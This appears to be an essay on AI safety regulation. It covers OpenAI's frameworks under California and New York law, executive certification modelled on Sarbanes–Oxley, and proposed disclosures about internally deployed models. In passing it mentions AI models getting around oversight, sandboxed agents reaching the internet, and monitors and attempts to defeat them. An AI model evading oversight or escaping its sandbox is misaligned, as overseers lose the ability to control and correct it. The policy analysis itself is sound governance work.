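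OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework and its legal framework describe dangerous hacking and biological abilities in nearly the same words, but they commit the company to different responses. Under the Preparedness Framework, when a model reaches the highest level, Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The legal framework requires no such halt at the matching level, Tier 3. In that framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

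OpenAI's legal framework also differs from the statute on internal use. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's framework covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", and only for the risk of getting around oversight. OpenAI seems to have treated the law's one example as the whole duty. Catastrophic risk from internal use would also include an employee using an unreleased model to help design a weapon.

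A promise to follow the framework is also hard to break when the framework is loosely worded. OpenAI writes that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning it isolates running models and limits their outgoing connections. If that sentence was in force in July, a prosecutor could cite agents that reached the internet as evidence of a breach. OpenAI could reply that restriction was the default and the agents overcame it. Wording such as "no model under test can reach the internet" would have left much less room for dispute.

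Legal liability encourages this sort of drafting even in a company that means well. The expected cost of a promise is roughly

(chance that some team breaks it) × (fine + legal costs + damage to reputation).

When many teams have to comply, the chance that at least one fails can be high even if each team is reliable. A lawyer who can't make the teams more reliable can still lower the risk of a breach by writing "as appropriate" into the commitment. The less control leaders have over their subordinates, the more attractive this vague wording becomes.

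Keeping the stronger promises in a separate document probably lowers the legal risk but doesn't remove it. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That covers anything OpenAI writes in the Preparedness Framework, but the company can use the good-faith defence for those statements. California could also argue that the two documents form a single framework, since OpenAI says they describe its practices "together" and the legal document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how it governs deployment.

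New York's wording may limit the vagueness a little. Its law requires a framework that describes "in detail" how a developer "handles" each subject, while California's requires one that describes how the developer "approaches" it.

### What executives' signatures add

Neither California nor New York makes an executive sign a statement that the company followed its framework. Financial law has required something similar since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood. They must also accept responsibility for the controls that bring information up to them, and confirm that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls. An executive who knowingly certifies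 a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the act was wilful.

A chief executive can't check every plant's accounts, so many companies collect certificates from subordinates before she signs. This is called *sub-certification*, and the Act doesn't require it. A plant's accountant signs for the plant, the head of the division signs for all its plants, and the finance chief relies on the division heads.

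An AI developer could do the same each quarter. The head of each team would confirm that she had received the monitoring rule, list every run that used no monitor, and report any instruction she couldn't carry out. A team that had ignored the rule would have to admit it or lie in writing. The form would also prove that the team had received the rule, which is often the hardest fact to establish afterwards. It would not catch honest mistakes, so someone would have to check a few of the answers against the computing cluster's records.

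Signing becomes routine when the form is general, everyone uses the same wording and nothing happens to those who sign wrongly. Suppose the leadership is 80% confident that a team complied, and teams that complied always sign. If 90% of teams that broke the rule would also sign, a signature raises the leadership's confidence only to 82%. If only 30% of them would sign, because the form asks for specific dates and the company checks the answers, a signature raises that confidence to 93%.

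A perfect set of signatures can even be a warning. With 30 teams, each 98% likely to comply in any quarter, the chance of a whole year without a single honest exception is

0.98^120 ≈ 0.09.

After two clean years, the chance falls below 1%. By then it is more likely that the teams are better than expected, or that the managers aren't reading what they sign.

Certificates can also protect the person at the top. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Fifteen former executives, including all five former finance chiefs, pleaded guilty to taking part in a vast accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009, a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

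Research on the effect of certification is mixed. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied large American companies whose executives had to certify their accounts in the summer of 2002, and found that investors hardly reacted. Beverly Hirtle found that the share prices of bank holding companies rose slightly when their chief executives certified the accounts. Both studies measure what investors learned, which is not quite the same as whether the accounts became more honest.

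A study by Sarah Rice and David Weber bears more directly on routine signing. They looked at companies that later corrected their accounts and had weak financial controls when they made the errors. Only a minority had reported those weaknesses at the time, although the Act required them to assess their controls. There is less public evidence about sub-certificates, since companies rarely publish them. Later tests did not reproduce a well-known finding that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021. Although that finding was about where people sign rather than whether signing helps, its failure is a reason not to expect much from the signature itself.

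The checking behind the signature probably matters more than the signature itself. Sarbanes–Oxley also required auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion on financial controls. Illinois's annual audit comes closest to this, but it would miss a team turning off a monitor in March and restoring it in April.

### What to report about internal models

The laws require summaries about internal use but do not settle what those summaries should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a list. The paper focuses on models that do *privileged tasks*, such as AI research, evaluating other models, creating training data or maintaining the developer's core systems. It includes models sold to the public if staff also use them for this work.

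They group their questions under four headings. Capabilities covers how internal models differ from public ones and how much of the company's computing the internal models use. Usage covers what the models do and how long they run without human direction. Safety mitigations includes monitors and attempts to defeat them, and governance includes who has access and which uses the company forbids.

Because answering everything would be a burden, they give priority to four questions:

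1. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
2. How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to internal models?
4. What share of changes to its main training systems does a human expert review, and how?

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted assessors would get the details. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, while a report after each major change is more informative but relies on the company to notice it. Charnock and colleagues also describe another group's proposal that developers report whenever something invalidates their earlier argument that a model is safe.

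Before July 2026, OpenAI could have answered the question about safeguards truthfully without revealing that some of its hacking tests had no monitor. The fourth question is harder to answer with a general policy because the answer must be a share, although changes that a reviewer only skimmed would still count toward it.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the reports create a written record that regulators can use later. That may be true of the company's leaders, but it is less true of a team that supplies the figures. The state would fine the company and not the team, so the team may prefer to hide an awkward number.

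They considered asking how many internal deployments a developer has at one time and how long each has been running, but gave this a lower priority than it may deserve for checking subordinate teams. They expect much of the initial cost of reporting to come from building an inventory of internal models, so a company that already has one could add the count at little extra cost. A regulator could then compare the count with what an auditor finds in their own search of the computing cluster.
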